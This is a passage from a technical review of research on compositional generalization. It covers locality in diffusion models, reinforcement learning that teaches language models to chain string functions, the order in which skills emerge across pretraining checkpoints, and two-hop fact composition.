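The formula provably works if each concept controls its own set of pixels, independently of all other pixels, and leaves the rest distributed as in the background. Objects in separate places in an empty scene nearly meet this condition. Bradley and colleagues combined several single-object models this way, but the results got worse as more objects hid or cast shadows on one another. When they replaced the empty background with images of one object in a random place, the program often drew no objects.

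The condition can also apply to colour channels. Yellow objects differ from the grey background mainly in the blue channel. They combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta objects, whose blue channel resembles the background's, but not with red, green, brown or grey ones.

A style such as "oil painting" affects every pixel, so it can't have pixels of its own. The formula still provably defines the right combination if the concepts separate in some set of underlying features, even if those features are unknown, but generating images from that combination may be difficult. In the paper's examples, "dog" combined well with "red hat" but gave odd results with "horse", since "dog" and "horse" both determine the main subject. The examples illustrate the proofs, and both concern combining separate scores, not what a single network learns.

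Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, applied the idea to single networks. The networks trained on images from CLEVR, a program that draws simple solid objects. Each image showed one to three objects and had a label for their locations. The networks were then tested on generating more than three objects. Bradley calls a score local if each pixel's score depends only on a few relevant pixels and a few relevant parts of the label, usually nearby ones. Bradley proved that such a score is equivalent to the clean separation described above, provided the sets of pixels match.

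The table gives the largest number of objects each network could handle. The standard was lenient. At least half the images had to contain the full number, and 90 percent had to be missing no more than two.

| Location label | Ordinary network | Network restricted to local scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grid that marks every object | 7 | Not tested |
| Grid that marks one object at random | 2 | 9 |
| List of all the objects' coordinates | 3 | 9 |

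In the network that reached seven objects, the score near each requested location depended mainly on the part of the label for that location while the image was still very noisy. The two unsuccessful networks lacked this property. Across several models and stages of training, networks with more local scores also generalized to more objects. This is a correlation, but Bradley also found causal evidence. When he rebuilt the two unsuccessful networks so that their scores had to be local and retrained them on the same data and labels, both generalized. A restricted network trained only on single objects could draw up to five, though some merged, while the ordinary version never drew more than one.

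This is the strongest causal evidence in these studies, although the alteration took place before training. It shows that locality is enough to produce generalization here. It doesn't prove that the successful ordinary network relies on locality. Proving that would require disrupting locality in the trained network.

Bradley also examined SDXL, a public text-to-image model. When the prompt named three animals and gave each its own part of the picture, SDXL rarely put them all in the right places, and each word affected different parts of the image about equally. Inside the network, concepts from different categories, such as animals and art styles, had more distinct effects than concepts from the same category, with average similarities of 0.27 to 0.33 across categories and 0.41 to 0.47 within them. Fully separate concepts would have a similarity of zero, so the separation is partial at best.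 This evidence is again correlational.

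## Whether the toy results hold for large pretrained language models

Toy experiments could reveal a general pattern of behaviour in large language models, a mechanism inside them, or a law that makes numerical predictions about them. Each possibility needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | Example from the toy experiments | Evidence needed from large models |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Practice on single functions does not teach a network to chain them | The same behaviour in models pretrained on ordinary text |
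| Mechanism | Lower layers retrieve one fact and upper layers use it to find another | Changes to internal states that alter the answer as the mechanism predicts |
| Law | The score on a combination is the product of the scores on its parts | A number calculated in advance, then measured |

A large model can show the same pattern as a toy model without sharing its mechanism, because two networks can fail at the same task for different reasons. Most of the evidence since 2025 comes from open models with up to about 30 billion parameters, which researchers can retrain and inspect. This evidence is less informative about the strongest commercial systems.

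### String functions taught to a pretrained model

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, gave a pretrained model a task much like the function sequences of Ramesh and colleagues. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used 25 string functions, such as removing the vowels or appending the reversed string, and gave them uninformative names like "func_16" so that the model could not rely on what it had learned about familiar names.

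In the first stage of training, the model learned the functions one at a time. The researchers showed it the code of a function, collected its written-out answers and kept the correct ones. They then fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples with the code removed from the prompts, so it had to recall what each function does from its name alone.

The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. The model earned a reward only if the final string was correct. It could write out intermediate strings, which makes the task closer to the step-by-step format than to the direct one, but it received no worked examples of a chain. The researchers split the functions into two groups and used only one group in this stage. They tested the model on chains of functions from the other group, which it had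 practised individually but never combined.

After reinforcement learning on single functions, Llama got about 90 percent of single functions right, but less than 25 percent of chains of two and almost none of the longer chains. Reinforcement learning that included chains of two raised accuracy from 5 to about 30 percent on chains of three, and from 1 to about 15 percent on chains of four. The toy transformers of Ramesh and colleagues also failed to chain functions they had practised only singly, and improved greatly with a few longer examples. Llama's improvement was smaller and shrank quickly as the chains got longer.

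The training method mattered as well as the examples. In a control experiment using rejection fine-tuning, the model repeatedly generated answers to the same chains of two and trained only on the correct ones. Its accuracy on chains of three improved by less than one percentage point. Reinforcement learning may have worked better because it also makes incorrect answers less probable.

The researchers used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify the answers to chains of three. Without reinforcement learning on chains, more than half the answers ignored the composition, for example by applying only one of the functions, and more than 35 percent got its structure wrong. After training on chains of two, no answers ignored the composition, and the most common error was a mistake in a single function.

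Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the model a new skill. On chains of five, the gap between the model before and after training grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt per problem to about 25 with 1,024. Critics argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent at giving answers it could already produce, but if so, allowing many attempts should have closed the gap.

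This is good evidence against simple reshuffling of answers, but reinforcement learning may have undone a recently learned tendency to stop after one function instead of teaching the model to chain functions. The first stage had trained the model on 116,000 solutions that apply one function and stop, while Llama's earlier pretraining data presumably included a great deal of code with nested functions. A strong tendency to stop could make all 1,024 attempts fail. An experimenter could test this by including one worked chain in the first-stage model's prompt. If accuracy then jumped, the model already had the ability to chain, much like the hidden capabilities in diffusion models.

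The training also helped on a different task, Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. All but one of the models in this comparison had first practised basic Countdown problems, and none received reinforcement learning on Countdown:

| Training | Accuracy with three numbers |
|---|---|
| Basic practice only | About 17% |
| Basic practice, then reinforcement learning on single string functions | About 20% |
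| Basic practice, then reinforcement learning that included string chains | 35% |
| Reinforcement learning that included string chains, without Countdown practice | Complete failure |

The model therefore needed the basic skills of the new task, but could use what it had learned elsewhere about chaining. Countdown involves searching for a solution as well as carrying out steps in order, so the model may have learned a general habit of working through problems in stages.

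### What each stage of training supplies

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, asked what fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each contribute. They took 24 string functions from the earlier study and added ten routing rules that determine which earlier results a step receives. For example, one rule gives the third step only the first result, while another gives it the first and second results joined together.

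In the main comparison, two different training runs started from the same model, which had been fine-tuned on three-step worked solutions. Each run had 300 steps of reinforcement learning, and the resulting models were tested on new four-step combinations.

| Training | Accuracy on new four-step problems |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on single operations | 14.8% |
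| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on three-step problems | 42.6% |

Part of the advantage may arise because a three-step problem resembles the test more closely than a single operation does, and because it gives the model three operations to practise instead of one. Kong and colleagues reduced this concern with another experiment, in which they removed eight functions from the reinforcement learning data, then returned them either singly or inside chains. The other functions still appeared in chains, so the model always had practice in chaining. Even so, functions returned singly did not work well in deeper chains, while those returned inside chains largely did. Toy networks had the same difficulty with displaced functions and isolated facts.

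Fine-tuning still had to introduce every function. When it left out four, accuracy on new three-step combinations after reinforcement learning was 36 percent, compared with 55 percent when it covered them all. Reinforcement learning helped most on new combinations when its problems did not overlap with the fine-tuning problems.

Kong and colleagues explain this with a theory of what a model can learn from each training stage. If every training problem comes with one standard solution, the model can't learn which parts of the solution belong together and which only happen to appear together. Reinforcement learning lets the model try variations, but it can strengthen a useful variation only if the model sometimes produces it and the reward favours it.

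That condition may explain why studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach composition by itself. Yuan and colleagues generated 16 answers to each problem and discarded the problem if all of them failed, since the model then had nothing to learn from. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts will solve about 81 percent of problems at least once in 16 tries, compared with fewer than 2 percent for a model that succeeds in 0.1 percent of its attempts. Their model could already solve some chains of two before training on them.

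In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, reinforcement learning used longer problems, with three to five linked calculations. Although the model had the individual skills, it did not improve unless fine-tuning had included two-part examples. The paper describes this result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar problem with chains of four string functions. Accuracy stayed below 3 percent with direct reinforcement learning, while a model first given supervised practice with compositions started at about 40 percent and reached 50 percent with half as much training. These results make sense if a model has to succeed occasionally before rewards can help.

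Experiments on mathematics agree that practising skills separately is often not enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often brought a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model above 69 percent on individual skills, but the gains rarely carried over to problems that combined two of them. *Composition-RL* (2026) links mathematics problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. Models that trained on linked pairs did better on linked triples than models that trained on the original problems:

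| Parameters | Trained on original problems | Trained with linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

The models in the middle column already solved many triples without training on linked problems. They had evidently learned during pretraining or earlier post-training to use the result of one math problem in the next. Llama rarely did this with the invented string functions it had just learned, so that failure may overstate how badly a model combines familiar skills.

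The kind of combination also matters. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model learned through reinforcement learning to write programs that simulate moving objects. It then solved 60 to 70 percent of problems with unseen combinations of features, such as a moving box with gravity, compared with almost none before the training. The paper attributes this success to the fact that a programmer can often merge two working modules without inventing a new method. The model still solved almost none of the problems that required qualitatively new behaviour.

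The paper also calls a sharp jump near step 200 grokking, but the curve shows success on the training problems, so it isn't evidence of late generalization. The curve counts only programs that pass every test.

Training on composed tasks can also improve the individual skills. Kong and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on three-step problems raised accuracy on single functions by 43.7 percentage points. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on composed tasks transferred to individual skills better than the reverse.

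### The order of learning in saved checkpoints

Post-training experiments begin with a finished model, so they can't show when abilities arose during pretraining. For that, researchers need checkpoints. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, used them to test whether composite abilities follow their parts. They studied models from the OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 projects, whose developers release checkpoints, with sizes from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. (The paper mentions nine models, but its 45 pairwise comparisons involve ten.)

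The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. A simple task might turn "run" into "running", and a composite version might also put the result in capitals. They gave each model a few examples in the prompt and counted only exact answers as correct. A task "emerged" at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed level, such as 80 percent, even if the gain was gradual.

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in three cases before both. The multiplicative account therefore predicts the usual order, but exceptions are common. The count may also overstate support for the account, because a part and a composite that emerged between the same two checkpoints count as being in order. Such ties are likely with about 20 checkpoints over up to a trillion tokens.

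Some exceptions could come from shortcuts. A model can give the first letter of "running" by looking at "run", without forming "running". This shortcut could explain why a composite emerges before one of its parts, but not before both, because the model would still need to find a first letter. All three cases in which the composite came before both parts involved the first-letter task, so the prompts or the accuracy threshold may have made that task look harder alone than in combination.

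Different models learned the tasks in a similar order. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two models learn the tasks in exactly the same order, ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81 when a task counted as learned once a model reached a fixed accuracy. The correlation was substantially lower when the researchers instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a given share of its own best score.

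Learning skills in a consistent order doesn't prove that the composites depend on their parts, because harder tasks would tend to come later in every model even if none of them used the others. The toy experiments can test dependence by removing a part from the training data and retraining. Doing this for a large model would take far more compute, and it would be hard to strip ordinary text of every example of a skill such as forming plurals.

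Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the learning curves of 26 composite tasks. For each task, they averaged the model's internal states over prompts it answered correctly to get a function vector. They then predicted the task's accuracy at each checkpoint from the accuracy of tasks with similar vectors.

| Tasks used for the prediction | *R*² across models | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks and other composites | 0.68 to 0.84 | About 11 percentage points |
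| Simple tasks only | 0.49 to 0.86 | About 24 percentage points |

Here *R*² is a squared correlation, which measures how closely two curves match in shape, even if one is much higher. Simple tasks thus often predicted the shape of a composite's curve fairly well but its accuracy poorly. The researchers take this as a sign that composites share something that can't be seen in their parts.

The method also can't yet forecast accuracy. It predicts a task's accuracy at a checkpoint from other tasks' accuracy at the same checkpoint, and it needs some correct answers to the composite task to build the vector. The researchers also left out tasks whose accuracy hardly changed, mostly ones that involved reversing a string and stayed near zero. The test therefore can't show whether the method could distinguish abilities that will emerge from those that won't, which a developer would want to know in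 advance.

It also doesn't show whether abilities exist before prompts can elicit them, because it measures only the answers to ordinary prompts. Function vectors could help test this. If inserting a task's vector from a later checkpoint made an earlier one succeed, the earlier checkpoint might already have had the ability. Researchers would have to check that the vector didn't supply the missing ability itself, the same problem that arose with the borrowed embedding module in the diffusion experiments.

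A problem's structure can matter as well as its number of parts. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked a model during reinforcement learning on Countdown. The model learned solutions that divide the work evenly between two sub-calculations before solutions that build one long chain. A theory based only on the number of operations would not predict this difference.

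### Two facts in a single pass

Wang and colleagues' two-hop task required a network to combine two stored facts without writing down the entity that links them. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, adapted this test to ordinary English. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, an employer, other attributes, one friend and one enemy. They trained small language models from scratch on biographies of everyone, then asked the models questions such as when a person's friend was born.

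Only some of the people appeared in training examples that combined two facts. The others had friends and enemies only within their own group, so they appeared nowhere in those examples. The table gives results for GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters.

| Combined examples in pretraining | Accuracy for people in such examples | Accuracy for the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the person in between | 2% | 2% |
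| Sentences that leave that person out | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds, in sentences and in a database-like notation | 76% | 1% |

When trained without examples that combined facts, the model recalled 97 percent of single facts but could answer almost no questions that joined two. Larger versions, with up to 774 million parameters, also scored 1 percent on the two-fact questions. This is the same failure seen in toy networks trained on isolated facts, but in natural language.

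The scores of 54 and 76 percent may not show composition either. The tested questions were absent from fine-tuning, but the paper's description suggests that pretraining included statements of the same combined facts. The model could then have memorized those statements and learned only to recognize them in question form. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the model learned associations for particular people instead of a reusable method. Scores on questions that combined three facts stayed near 1 percent in every condition.

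A much larger experiment suggests that storage is not the only obstacle, because models struggled even when all the facts were in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said who else was born in the same year as each of them. The model had to give the birth year of one of these other people. Even the best transformers got only about 50 percent right, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing among the three years, and most of this advantage vanished when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

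Models can succeed under other conditions. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on puzzles made from familiar facts. A prompt might list cities, each followed by the currency of its country, without naming the countries. With 20 examples, the model reached high accuracy. However, familiar facts often appear together in text, so the model may have had direct associations to draw on, which the invented biographies rule out.

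Karmim and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that found the same weakness in models from the Claude, Gemini and Mistral families. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the results don't establish how well the strongest current systems combine facts. A reasoning model can also write down the first fact before looking up the second, so its good score is relevant to the single-pass claim only if the test prevents this.

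### How ordinary training differs from the toy worlds

One reason toy results may not hold for large models is that language has no agreed list of concepts. Natural concepts also tend to occur together, which made even the three-attribute experiment on CelebA faces hard to interpret. Which abilities count as "atomic" therefore depends partly on the tester. Liu and colleagues explicitly don't claim that their simple tasks are the smallest units of a model's computation.

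Tokens also have more roles in ordinary text than in the function task, where each function has its own token, used for nothing else. The word "run" can refer to a race, a program or a hole in a stocking, and the same weights must handle all these uses. So a toy network may separate abilities cleanly in a way that a language model can't.

Web text also mixes problems of every depth, from single calculations to long worked solutions, and includes answers without any working. Ramesh and colleagues found that the mixture of short and long sequences changed the order in which their networks learned them, so the order found with one artificial mixture may not hold for web text. Outside researchers also rarely know whether a test combination was in the pretraining data, so the tests on Llama and Gemma in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* could control only the fine-tuning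 data.

Toy studies and language models can also differ in their training objective. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that controlled studies of two-hop reasoning train a network only on the answer, while language models learn to predict every token. They designed transformers that process the input twice and pass the linking entity to the second round as an ordinary input token. When trained only on answers, two of three versions combined unfamiliar facts almost perfectly. When the same design had to predict every token, its accuracy rose and then declined. During the decline, the model still recalled both facts, but the second hop failed. A solution that works under the toy objective can therefore disappear under the objective used to train real models.

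Finally, post-training affects which abilities a model shows. After fine-tuning on single functions, Llama mostly ignored the composition in a chain, regardless of what it had previously learned about nested functions. This makes it hard to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training by testing a finished chat model.

Many of these researchers accept these limits and use toy experiments to generate hypotheses. Kong and colleagues describe synthetic tasks as a way to isolate causes, not as a substitute for realistic benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues warn that real skills have less clear boundaries than string functions and combine in more varied ways. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts in the same long document could replace explicit combined examples.

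This defence is reasonable, because the objections explain why a toy result might fail to transfer but do not show that it does fail. It also means that repeating the result in another toy setting adds little support for the hypothesis. More useful studies change an artificial feature of the original experiments, such as the training objective or the language of the examples.

### Patterns, mechanisms and laws

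The best-supported pattern is that models need practice combining skills. It appears in pretrained models of several sizes, in string functions and mathematics, and under different training methods. It is only a tendency, since pretrained models can already combine many familiar skills without special training. The evidence that models learn parts before combinations is weaker, because the checkpoint study found many exceptions and can't show that the combinations depend on the parts.

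The evidence for shared mechanisms is more limited. In the Gemma 2 puzzles, the researchers found signs that the model first represents the missing link and then uses it to reach the answer, as the toy networks did. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reviews studies of other language models that often retrieve the linking entity but fail to use it in their higher layers. This resembles the half-formed circuit that Wang and colleagues found at the start of grokking. Minegishi and colleagues also found their signature of analogy in pretrained models, but it developed from layer to layer rather than during training.

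These similarities make it plausible that toy models and large models use the same mechanism for some tasks. They don't show that large models acquire it in the same way, because a finished model contains no record of how its circuits formed. To show that, researchers would need to repeat the interventions on a series of checkpoints and find that the second hop becomes effective when the model starts to answer correctly.

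The numerical laws have the least support. If accuracy on two facts were the product of the accuracies on each, a model that recalls 97 percent of single facts should answer about 94 percent of questions that combine two, but Karmim and colleagues measured 1 percent. The product rule fails here because it assumes that a model that recalls both facts can always connect them.

Yuan and colleagues' results allow a fairer test, because their model had learned to connect the functions. On chains of three, 28 percent of its answers were correct, and about 55 percent contained mistakes only in single functions. If both figures are shares of all answers, the model handled the structure in about 83 percent of cases and gave the correct answer in about a third of those, which implies about 70 percent accuracy per function. At that accuracy, it should solve about 14 percent of chains of five, but it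 solved only around 5 percent.

Longer chains probably make each step harder, for instance because functions that append or repeat text produce longer strings. A product rule could account for this by using a separate accuracy for each step. But researchers would then have to measure those accuracies within the chain, so they could no longer use the rule to predict the chain's accuracy from separate tests of its parts.

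The laws about training data are even harder to test. The formula of Abedsoltan and colleagues requires the number of operations at each step, and the percolation threshold requires a count of the entities and properties that can be linked, but ordinary text provides neither number. A narrower test is possible with models whose training data is public. Researchers could choose one family of facts, count how often each appears alone and in combination, and predict which two-hop questions the next checkpoint will answer correctly.
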